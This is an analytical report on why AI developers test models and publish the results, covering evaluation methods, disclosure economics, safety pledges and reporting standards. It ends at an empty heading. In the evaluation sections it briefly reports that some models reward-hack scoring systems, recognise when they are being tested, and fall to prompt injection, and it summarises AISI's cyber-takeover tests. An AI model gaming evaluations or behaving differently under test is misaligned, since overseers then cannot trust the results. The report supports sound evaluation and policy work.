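# Incentives for AI developers to improve evaluation methods and publish the results

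## What AI developers test, what they publish and what they gain from it

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Regulators, customers and researchers depend heavily on the results because few of them could run such tests themselves. But the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them, and decides which results to publish. Governments and others have tried to change this arrangement through pledges, disclosure laws, compulsory audits, funding for better tests, and legal protection for outside testers. How well these measures can work depends on what developers gain or lose by testing well and publishing the results.

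### What the tests look like

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when instructed to try. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

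Behavior evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

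Safeguard evaluations measure whether a model's protections withstand an attack. Gray Swan also tried 15 indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded against one Nvidia model with a probability of 94.3%, and against Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a probability of 2.3%. Google therefore had one model at the bottom of one ranking and another at the top of the next, so a company could look careful or careless depending on which test it chose to feature.

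Developers describe a model's tests, results and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, mental health and political even-handedness, among other topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update to an earlier card, adds tests of whether models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users.

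The cards refer to the developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding how to respond. Anthropic's framework sets a lower level for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher level for help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached only the lower level, and it released the model with the biological safeguards it already used on comparable models.

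*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure for judging whether a model is safe. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to perform those proxies. If the model succeeds, this triggers a response, such as withholding it. If it fails, that counts as evidence of safety only if the evaluators tried hard enough and nobody could do the dangerous task without also being able to do the proxy.

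### Four separate decisions

A developer decides whether to test for a given danger, how well to test, what to publish, and whether to let outsiders check. It can do well on one of these and badly on another. A company may publish little about thorough tests, or hundreds of pages of results from weak ones. It may invite outside testers but give them too little time or access to find much.

Outsiders can read what a company publishes, but the quality of the work behind it is much harder to judge. A policy aimed at one decision, such as what to publish, can also affect another, such as what to test. If the law requires a company to publish every result, the company can still avoid bad news by not running tests that might produce it.

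### Why the tests are still weak

Evaluation science aims to make evaluations valid, repeatable and informative about real use. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) called for such a field after studies showed that trivial changes to a question's format could move a model's accuracy by several points, and in extreme cases by as many as 76. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing with the testing of cars and medicines, where regulators keep checking products after sale and use the results to inform the tests done before sale. It cites a survey of evaluations up to December 2023 in which fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system.

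Doubtful validity is the most basic weakness. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is valid if its scores track the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling. Many published differences between models may be real, but readers can't tell from articles that lack these estimates or tests. The review covered academic papers, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests that developers run in-house.

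Weak elicitation means failing to draw out a model's full ability. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours. No model finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. Where more tokens do help, a low score may reflect a low limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability claim without its test setup describes little more than a testing configuration.

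Benchmarks also become less useful when they can no longer separate the best models, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. This ratio, R, is used to calculate an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best score is 95% and the fifth-best is 92%, the index is 0.79, which is classed as "high".

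The count of 29 deserves some caution because it depends on how the index treats benchmark size. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. With the full number, the index in the same example falls below 0.001. When they checked the effect of this change, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. They also found that keeping test questions private gave little protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

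Safety tests saturate too. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, so AISI could not determine the limits of their abilities.

The newest difficulty is that models can recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Also, a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested if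 no one asks.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which steering a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-relevant behavior, in different directions for different models. It also cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Doubt about whether awareness changed a model's behavior can be enough to keep evaluators from reaching a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

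### What a developer gains and what it pays

Some testing can help developers win customers. Weidinger and colleagues note that benchmark scores appear in marketing material and procurement guidelines. OpenAI had a good result to report when it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a security model available to selected partners and enterprise security teams. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* says the model stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time in a test designed to make it exceed them, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

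Developers also benefit from early warning of problems. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the company for reporting this plainly, so its candor brought a small gain in reputation. A developer may also hope to shape the rules, because if a law ties duties to particular tests, the company that designed those tests starts with an advantage.

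One disincentive is the cost of testing. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large academic test suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialized chips. Tests of long autonomous tasks need far more computing. AISI estimates that a model uses billions of tokens on work that would take a person a week. Testing also takes time. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them. Bad results can embarrass developers and reduce sales. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's abilities, and is working to make its filters block fewer harmless requests.

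Publishing has further drawbacks. A court can treat a written result as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Rivals can learn from a detailed method what to measure and train for. In biology or hacking, the method may also help an attacker, which specialists call an information hazard.

These incentives favor some tests over others. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers and the press both reward startling capability results, since a model that can hack is evidently also a powerful product. Misbehavior rates are harder to turn into headlines, and a rate of 1% is nearly as newsworthy as 50%. Leicht adds that alarming results seldom affect release, so the public learns to ignore them. The 2026 system cards only partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic released the models, but they changed refusal settings and safeguards in response to the results.

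A developer guided by these incentives alone would look hardest for faults that customers notice, and less hard for harms that fall on strangers.

### Why nobody wants to pay for a better method

A published test method is what economists call a public good, because any developer can use it without leaving less for others. Suppose that a method costs $10 million to develop and saves each of five developers $4 million. Together they save $20 million, but a company that develops it alone loses $6 million, so each waits for another to go first. The method also benefits the public, which adds to its total value but not to any developer's return. Keeping the method secret is a poor solution, because customers and regulators have little reason to trust a test that they cannot inspect. Models also soon score near the maximum on good tests, so a developer that pays for one must expect to pay for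 its replacement.

Apollo Research urged large developers to fund the science of evaluations because they profit from better methods. Developers do profit as a group, so each can leave the funding to others. Some funding has come from elsewhere. AISI built Inspect, a testing platform, with public funds. Li and colleagues developed EvalDetectBench in a research program with AISI co-authors and released it openly. Gray Swan says it funds its public rankings itself and keeps editorial control, but it also develops tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks.

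### Who receives the results

A developer can report test results to the public, to a regulator or to an outside evaluator. Public reports let anyone compare companies and find mistakes, but they must leave out dangerous details and usually omit trade secrets. A regulator can receive this information in confidence and, where the law allows, punish false statements, but the public then has to trust the regulator. An outside evaluator with good access can rerun the tests and challenge the company's interpretation of the results.

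A dispute in November 2026 shows the value of an outside challenge, which gives readers more than the company's own account. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety framework. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate left no room for confidence in that conclusion. The point remains open because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

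Policy tools differ in which decision they reach, and each leaves a gap.

| Decision | Tools that act on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Pledges; laws that make evaluation compulsory | A weak test may satisfy the duty |
| How well to test | Grants and prizes; shared testing software; technical standards | Developers may ignore the better method |
| What to publish | Public-report laws; duties to report to a regulator; leaderboards | A company can avoid finding bad news |
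| Whether to let outsiders check | Compulsory audits; access agreements; legal protection for researchers | Outsiders may see only what the company shows them |

Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, where this is safe, and justify them to outside experts. If the justification fell short, development would have to stop. They say nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might act autonomously. The rule would therefore halt much of the work on frontier models unless it were applied loosely, in which case it would only add another document to the system card.

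## What economic theory predicts for voluntary and compulsory disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much sellers will reveal about their products when no law requires it. They first concluded that sellers would reveal nearly everything. Later work showed that this holds only under conditions that many markets do not meet, and that a duty to disclose can lead companies to test less. Both findings are relevant to AI developers.

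### Why buyers may read silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains voluntary disclosure with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples for free after the sale. If silent sellers receive the price of an average box, a seller with 100 apples earns more by disclosing the number. That lowers the average among the silent boxes, so the seller with 99 apples also gains by disclosing, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this process unraveling. Only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, so buyers can treat silence as bad news.

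Vague statements do not help the seller. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist, which matters for new products because they often have a single seller and buyers know little about them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller who holds several pieces of data and may withhold any of them.

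Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to buyers if it is sound and 40 if it has a serious flaw. If buyers know that the developer has tested for the flaw, they will pay only 40 when the developer publishes nothing. A developer with a sound model will therefore publish, and buyers will learn the truth in both cases. A law that forced publication would add nothing here, although a law against lying would still matter.

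### Which assumptions fail for AI

For theory to predict voluntary disclosure, buyers have to know that the results exist. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check the seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer ran, so they cannot tell whether it hid a failure or never ran the test. Safety frameworks help a little, because readers can notice when a system card has no results for a danger that the framework names, but readers have no such guide for other tests.

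Buyers also have to be able to verify what developers disclose, but few outsiders can repeat a hacking evaluation. A ban on false statements doesn't solve this, because a developer can truthfully report a low score that it got by running the model with a low token limit.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that buyers are attentive enough to draw the skeptical conclusion. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found that the seller then reports the most favorable ones. A careful buyer responds by assuming that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and reports only five scores, the lowest of which is 80. The buyer should assume that the other 15 scores were 80 or lower, but cannot tell whether they were 79 or 10. A buyer who does not know there were 20 tests cannot draw even that conclusion.

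Publishing must also cost little. If a developer with a sound model earns 40 by staying silent and 100 by publishing a pass, it will publish unless doing so costs more than 60. The cost is probably far lower for most tests, but it could exceed 60 for a result that exposes a valuable trade secret or helps an attacker. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about these costs can itself lead companies to disclose unfavorable news systematically.

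The most serious problem for AI safety is that buyers may not care about the results of safety evaluations. Grossman ranks products by what buyers will pay for them, and treats differences that don't affect the price as unimportant because buyers don't mind which product they get. This is reasonable for goods like apples, but a retailer that wants an AI model to answer customers' questions may pay the same whether or not the model could help a stranger plan a biological attack. The developer then loses no sales by staying silent about that danger, so the unraveling that would otherwise force disclosure does not occur. A strong safeguard may even reduce the price if it also blocks harmless requests.

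Economic theory predicts that companies will disclose more about qualities that customers value than about harm to other people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which examines what companies reveal about their models, found less disclosure about risks than about capabilities. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered. Companies also described their protective measures in general terms, but did not share evaluations of whether the measures work. These findings fit the prediction but do not prove it, because companies may also withhold risk results for security reasons or have none to publish.

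*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of hidden quality in AI markets, argues that suppliers can feature favorable benchmarks and say little about limitations. It imitates this practice with partly informative labels. It also cites research on food labeling, which found that makers of better products tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while makers of worse ones often do not. Compulsory labels made the bad qualities visible and changed what people bought.

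Grossman's result may be stronger than it looks, because he assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news. AI developers, however, sell to the same customers for years and can lose their trust.

Grossman also offers warranties as a substitute for disclosure when buyers cannot verify quality. In the AI example, the developer could promise to pay 60 if the flaw appears. Buyers would then pay 100 without knowing anything about the test, and they would be suspicious of a developer that refused to make the promise. But a warranty works only if both sides can see when the product has failed and the buyer cannot cause the failure. Users of AI models can often cause it, through careless or malicious use. A warranty to the buyer also doesn't protect anyone else the model might harm.

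### How a duty to publish can reduce testing

The example so far assumed that the developer knows whether its model is sound, but in practice it must pay to find out. Suppose that sound and flawed models are equally common, so an untested model is worth 70 on average, and that a perfect test costs 5. Suppose also that disclosure is voluntary and buyers cannot see whether a developer ran the test.

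If buyers assume that a silent developer has not tested, they pay it 70. A developer that tests and hides bad results earns 100 half the time and 70 the other half, or 80 on average after the cost of the test, so every developer tests. Once buyers realize this, they treat silence as a failed test and pay only 40. Testing then earns 65 on average after its cost. That is less than the 70 developers would earn if nobody could test, but more than the 40 they would earn by not testing, so they keep testing and buyers end up fully informed.

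Now suppose that the law requires developers to publish every test result but does not require them to test, and that buyers can see whether a developer has tested. Buyers then don't take silence as a sign of a hidden failure, so a developer that doesn't test earns 70. One that tests earns 65, because it can no longer hide a failure. Developers therefore don't test, and buyers get no results.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, established this paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, considered the case where testing costs some companies more than others. Some companies then don't test even under voluntary disclosure, and those with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that didn't test.

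Suppose that half of all AI developers cannot afford the test. They stay silent, and so do the developers who test their models and find a flaw. Two thirds of the silent developers have not tested and one third are hiding a flaw, so buyers pay 60. That is 20 more than a model with a hidden flaw is worth and 10 less than an untested model is worth on average. Silence still lowers the price a developer receives, but by less than it should for those whose models failed the test.

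Testing is also worth more when disclosure is voluntary. A developer that tests earns 80 on average before the cost of the test, and one that doesn't test earns 60, so the test is worth up to 20. Under compulsory disclosure both earn 70, so the test is worth nothing. Polinsky and Shavell identify the same two causes. Developers gain more from testing when they can hide bad results, and they earn less without testing because buyers are suspicious of a developer that discloses nothing.

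The numerical example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that buyers always buy and that the developer can use the result only by showing it to them. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller analysis, a company also uses the result to set its price, so testing still has some value to the company under compulsory disclosure. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the test is worth half as much to the company as to society. Compulsory disclosure therefore reduces testing, usually below the level that is best for society, but does not eliminate it.

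Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure reveals bad results and keeps buyers from unfairly suspecting untested products. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more, so buyers see more good results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each is better, but they conclude that a government able to perfectly regulate how much companies test should also make them publish what they find. A duty to publish therefore needs to come with a duty to test, as in medicine, where companies must run trials before they can sell a new drug.

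A duty to publish also works only if an authority can find out which tests took place. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government can do this because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, powers that a private auditor lacks. If an AI developer can hide a test with bad results from the regulator as well as from buyers, it has the same choices as under voluntary disclosure.

### Why a duty to test needs a check on quality

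Rules that require testing usually leave much of the testing up to the company. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test how well their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

Suppose the law requires an AI developer to test for the flaw and publish the result but sets no standard for the test. A cheap test costs 1, passes every sound model and misses half of the flaws. Of four typical models, two sound and two flawed, it passes three and fails one flawed model. If buyers know how weak the test is, they pay 80 for a model that passes and 40 for one that fails, so the developer earns 69 on average after paying for the test. If buyers mistake the cheap test for the perfect one, they pay 100 for each pass and the developer earns 84.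 With the perfect test, it would earn only 65.

Even when buyers judge a test's quality correctly, the developer saves money by choosing the cheapest test allowed. These buyers pay 70 on average whichever test the developer uses, because a better test raises the price of sound models and lowers the price of flawed ones by offsetting amounts. Publishing the test's weakness would stop buyers from overpaying, but the developer would still have no reason to buy a better test. Better testing therefore requires someone to set a minimum quality and check that developers meet it.

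Buyers who mistake a weak test for a strong one are worse off than with no test. They pay 85 on average for models worth 70. A requirement to test can therefore do harm if people take it as proof of quality.

According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a public authority could improve that information and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass. Gill and Sgroi, in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, examine the choice between a soft test, which a product passes more often, and a tough one, which changes opinions more. In the example, the cheap test is the softer one, raising the price to 80 for three models in four, while the perfect test raises it to 100 for two in four.

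A cheap test is even weaker if the developer can repeat it and report only a pass. If each run independently has a 50% chance of missing the flaw, a flawed model has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Those five runs cost no more than one perfect test. A duty to publish every run would expose this practice, so compulsory disclosure is valuable once the law also requires testing.

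The same problem arises when a regulator sets the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a test that wrongly passes a known percentage of models that break the rules. Companies can respond by submitting many borderline or bad models, since some will pass. If a pass is worth 100 and each submission costs 15, a company can expect to profit from submitting models it knows are bad whenever the test wrongly passes more than 15% of them. A test that looks accurate for one honest applicant may therefore perform badly once companies choose what to submit.

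### When a developer has reason to want a better test

The example leaves out liability, the developer's own use of results, and repeated dealings. The first two can change which test pays best.

Suppose a flawed model does 100 of harm to people who never bought it, and the law makes the developer pay for all of it. An untested model then earns 20 on average, its price of 70 less expected damages of 50. A developer that runs the perfect test withholds a flawed model and earns 45. Alternatively, suppose there is no outside harm but the developer can repair any flaw it finds for 20. The perfect test then earns 85. The table gives average earnings after all costs and assumes that buyers see every result.

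| Situation | No test | Cheap test, buyers know its strength | Cheap test, buyers think it perfect | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 70 | 69 | 84 | 65 |
| Developer pays for harm to outsiders | 20 | 34 | 49 | 45 |
| Developer can repair a flaw | 70 | 79 | 94 | 85 |

Liability and repair both make the perfect test the most profitable choice if buyers know how strong each test is. If buyers mistake the cheap test for the perfect one, the cheap test is the most profitable in every row, so test quality still has to be checked with either incentive.

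Both incentives also have limits. A developer repairs a flaw for profit only if customers would pay more for a model without it, and many flaws that endanger third parties do not meet that condition. Liability works only if courts can trace the harm to the model and the developer can pay the damages, which in a large enough disaster could exceed everything the company owns.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the effect of a disclosure duty also depends on whether companies are liable for harm to customers under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Companies therefore take enough care to avoid paying, and a disclosure duty has the same effects as it would without liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the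 risk, and voluntary and compulsory disclosure lead to the same outcome. If customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, a strictly liable company gains by revealing bad news about the risk. An AI developer in that position would want to warn customers about dangerous uses.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that investors can sue for withholding bad news. The threat of a lawsuit discourages these companies from announcing good news, because investors have less reason to see silence as a bad sign. The paper still finds that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, especially when companies want to keep that information from rivals. For AI developers, the effect would depend on whether the law punishes silence more severely than it punishes knowledge of a danger. A developer has a reason not to run a test if the written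 result would mainly serve as evidence against the company.

Repeated dealings with customers may not deter a developer from passing off a cheap test as a perfect one. A developer that does so earns 84 until customers find out and 69 afterwards, still more than the 65 it would earn from the perfect test. To deter it, the loss of trust would have to cost it more than this, for example because customers move to a rival. That could well happen over a flaw that harms customers, but is less likely over one that harms only outsiders.

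### Formal models of AI regulation

Formal work on AI regulation from 2025 and 2026 deals mostly with questions related to disclosure rather than disclosure itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for example, is about safety requirements. In its model, one company builds a general AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule would, probably because the first company does less safety work when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. A similar problem could arise if the law required only the companies that adapt AI models to test them.

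*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to addressing disclosure. It describes a computer simulation of AI developers, evaluators, customers and regulators, and proposes two cases that the simulation could model but that the paper has not yet worked through. In the first, a regulator can force a developer to reveal internal test results or how it divides its research budget. In the second, a developer promises to spend a certain amount on safety, and the regulator later checks and penalizes it if it has broken the promise. The paper gives more attention to benchmark design, including how much of a test to keep private.

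## Voluntary pledges: from the White House commitments of 2023 to the Accord of 2026

Outsiders can use a public pledge, like a safety framework, to learn which test results to expect from a developer. But the developer often helps write the pledge and still decides whether to keep it. The largest developers made several sets of pledges between 2023 and 2026, and researchers have checked how well companies kept some of them.

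### What developers promised before the Accord

In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people attack a system to find its faults. They also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety evaluations the company had run, except where disclosure would be irresponsible. The scope covered only models more powerful than any already released. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

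The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. If a company could not keep a risk below its own threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments. They could still withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, a balance each company weighs for itself.

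Under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023, developers report publicly on the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of advanced systems. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code, with a standard questionnaire on how respondents identify, test and manage risks. About 20 organizations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers online. The questions cover general practices, so readers learn how a company describes its testing but little about how any particular model performed.

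At the India summit in February 2026, developers made narrower promises. They agreed to share aggregated findings on how people use AI and to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", which test whether systems work across languages and cultures. The second promise is about the quality of tests, which earlier pledges mostly left to the companies.

### How far companies kept their promises

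In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric for the eight commitments made in 2023 and scored the 16 signatories on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

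A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it did the work without disclosing it, and a careful company may prefer to say little about security. The scores are therefore a weak guide to how safely these companies behave. They better reflect how much the public learned from the pledge, since outsiders cannot check whether a company kept a promise if it publishes nothing about it.

The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which runs from 0 to 100, was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. Some of the 2024 rise occurred because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies used these to release facts they had not published before. Some of the later fall came from new questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and the set of companies also changed, so the three averages do not form a clean trend.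 Comparisons within one year are safer. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 on the same questions, so companies could evidently publish much of what they withhold.

The Seoul pledge had a more visible effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit, but by late 2025 twelve companies had. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

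The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% for its audit rules and 0% for its risk thresholds, while another does the reverse. If the two criteria count equally, each company scores 30% overall, but the ceiling is 60%. For the twelve real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

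| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would gain less in risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best existing promises score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development. Companies do not need new science to define how much risk they would accept, yet all twelve scored below 25% on this, often relying on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A test result has little effect if the company has not said in advance which result would change its plans.

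These scores deserve some caution. The researchers measured the frameworks against an ideal that a member of their team had helped to propose, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only what companies had written down and did not check whether companies followed it.

### A late system card: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and presented it as its most capable model. Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and Google opened it to all Gemini app users within days.

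Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". It said that it releases such versions in a limited way to gather feedback, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It also said that it had already run safety tests and adversarial red-teaming. Google therefore had results that the public could not see while already using the model.

Google published a six-page model card on April 16, three weeks after the release. Outside specialists complained that it contained little detail, and it did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published a fuller account later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them.

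The pledges do not settle this dispute. The 2023 commitments covered significant public releases but set no deadline for reports and did not specify whether an experimental version counts as a release. The Seoul text also set no deadline for reports on individual models. Google could therefore argue that it had kept its word, and its critics could fairly reply that a safety report is most useful before people start using the model.

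The definition of a frontier model caused a similar problem that month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it didn't need one because the model was not at the frontier. A developer that decides which of its own models count as frontier can narrow its promise with each release. California and other states later limited this freedom by requiring a report when a company deploys a frontier model.

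### What the published reports leave out

A card published on time may still give readers little useful information. Several groups have proposed standards for what a useful report contains and have surveyed how far existing reports fall short.

STREAM is a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological weapons. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report that follows the standard explains how the test relates to the threat, how evaluators built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how they reached their conclusion. It also gives baseline results, such as human scores. These details let a specialist judge whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to reveal it.

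Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at the circumstances of an evaluation, including who carried it out, what access they had and who paid them. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators such as METR and AISI. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points on nine items, where 2 meant a comprehensive account, and the average was 0.86.

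The reports did best on limitations (1.30) and the scope of the evaluation (1.25). They did much worse on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and what they received for the work. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on integrity, and none gave a full account. Quality also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication, so readers could not expect the same level of detail from one model to the next.

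Staufer and colleagues scored only how fully a report described the work, and a report could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and explaining why. The low scores are harder to excuse because a company could raise its score without running any new tests, by stating what access its evaluators had and how it paid them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a public tool that gathers scattered test results into a common format. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and shows exactly where each score came from. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is the accuracy of its answers on one part of a 500-question version of that benchmark, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

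The tool also flags 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric as missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the token limit. AISI's experiments show how much the token limit alone can change a result. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and developers' reports included 0.0%. Some of the gaps may arise because the tool draws on existing databases, which can miss details in a long system card.

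Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences do not show that anyone reported falsely, since the organizations may have used different settings, but they do suggest caution about the great majority of scores, which nobody else has checked.

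The tool is meant to improve reporting with little extra work for developers. According to Reuel and colleagues, evaluators have seldom adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, because this repeats work they have already done for a model card. Their tool fills in most fields automatically from published sources, but it can't recover a setting that the developer never released.

### The Accord of 2026: outside audits without publication

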